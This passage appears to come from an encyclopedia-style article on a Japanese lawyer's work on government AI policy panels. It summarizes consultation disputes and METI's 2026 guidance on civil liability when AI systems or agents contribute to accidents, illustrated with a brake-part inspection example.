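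Fukuoka has sat on the review committee for the AI Guidelines for Business, according to his firm. In April 2026, he called for a regular way for companies to report how the guidelines worked in practice. He also wanted the guidelines to fit with the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, because American companies use it.

He also cited traffic rules as an example of law that had not kept up. They make it difficult in practice for a humanoid robot to walk on a public road, because they were not written with such machines in mind. Fukuoka called for a review of the laws affecting robots, including the rules on responsibility.

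A public consultation on the revised plan drew about 9,000 comments, compared with 603 in a similar consultation on the first plan. In June 2026, after the consultation, Fukuoka said he suspected that bots had sent many of the new comments, and that such mass posting might even amount to criminal obstruction of business. He asked for technical and other countermeasures.

The minutes give no evidence for the suspicion, and other explanations are possible. Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher on the panel, took the comments as a sign of public concern about human rights and the environment, and wanted the government to show that it was willing to talk to citizens. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, objected in its submission that the consultation had lasted less than a week and asked for about a month.

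### Civil liability

Fukuoka was one of ten members of METI's study group on civil liability when it opened on 19 August 2025. The group examined who should pay when AI contributes to an accident or a financial loss. METI's guidance of April 2026 explains how existing law applies to such cases. It does not create new rights, and a court can reach a different conclusion.

Unclear liability discourages companies from using AI. If a system causes harm, the company using it, the developer that trained it and the supplier that installed it may all have played a part. A company that can't predict its share of the cost will find it hard to buy insurance or set a price. It may keep doing the work by hand, even if the AI would make fewer mistakes. The uncertainty also hurts victims, who may not know whom to sue.

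The two most important laws here are the Civil Code and the Product Liability Act. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, a person who intentionally or negligently violates someone's rights must compensate them. Negligence usually means failing to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and the victim has to prove it. Under the Product Liability Act, the victim must prove that a product was defective but doesn't have to prove negligence. The Act covers physical goods, so it can apply to a machine with AI inside but generally not to software sold separately.

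The guidance distinguishes between AI that assists human decisions and AI that people rely on in place of them. The difference affects the duty of care, meaning the precautions the law expects. If a person makes the final decision, the main question is whether they acted carefully. A doctor who uses AI to read a scan still has to exercise medical judgement and should not accept an obvious mistake.

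If nobody checks each result, there is no human decision to examine when the AI goes wrong, so the focus moves to how the company chose, tested and supervised the system. Requiring a person to recheck everything would defeat the purpose of using the system.

Suppose a company inspects brake parts for a car manufacturer, using AI to look for cracks in photographs, and one cracked part gets through and causes an accident.

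In the first version, the AI highlights suspicious areas and an employee examines every part. If a competent inspector would have seen the crack, the employee was probably negligent, even if the AI highlighted nothing. The inspection company would normally be liable for its employee's mistake.

In the second version, the AI accepts or rejects parts on its own. Suppose human inspectors used to miss five out of every 1,000 cracked parts, while the AI misses one. A single missed crack does not show that the company was careless, because returning to human inspection would let more cracks through. But the company might well be negligent if it had changed the lighting without retesting the system, or had ignored a rise in customer complaints.

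The developer doesn't run the inspection line and may not know that the lighting has changed. It could still be negligent if it tested the model badly, exaggerated its accuracy or hid a known weakness. If it had clearly warned that the model needed bright, even light, the inspection company would bear more of the responsibility for using the model in other conditions.

An injured driver might not need to sue the inspection company or the developer at first. The driver could claim against the manufacturer for the defective brake, and the manufacturer could then try to recover the money from either of them. Test results and maintenance records would matter a great deal in that dispute, because it may be impossible to explain why the model missed one particular crack.

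The division is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent might choose a supplier, negotiate a price and place an order, perhaps dealing with another company's agent. A person may have approved the overall goal without seeing any of the steps.

Fukuoka raised this gap at the June 2026 meeting of the Expert Panel, saying that both METI's guidance and the AI Guidelines for Business had left a full examination of agents for later. He said that uncertainty about responsibility was keeping Japanese companies from using agents and that the government needed to deal with it quickly. His criticism carries some weight because he had served on the study group. Ema also asked for clearer responsibility at the meeting, as did Miho Naganuma of the technology company NEC.

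Fukuoka had already made a bolder suggestion at the panel's first meeting, a month after the liability group opened, that the government consider a compensation fund. The fund could pay victims without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, but it could also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents if careless companies paid no more than careful ones. The minutes do not record who would finance the fund or which injuries it would cover.

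At the end of the June meeting, Matsuo announced a new working group on the legal and institutional framework for AI, citing the growing risks from AI and cyberattacks. He did not say whether the group would also address liability for agents.
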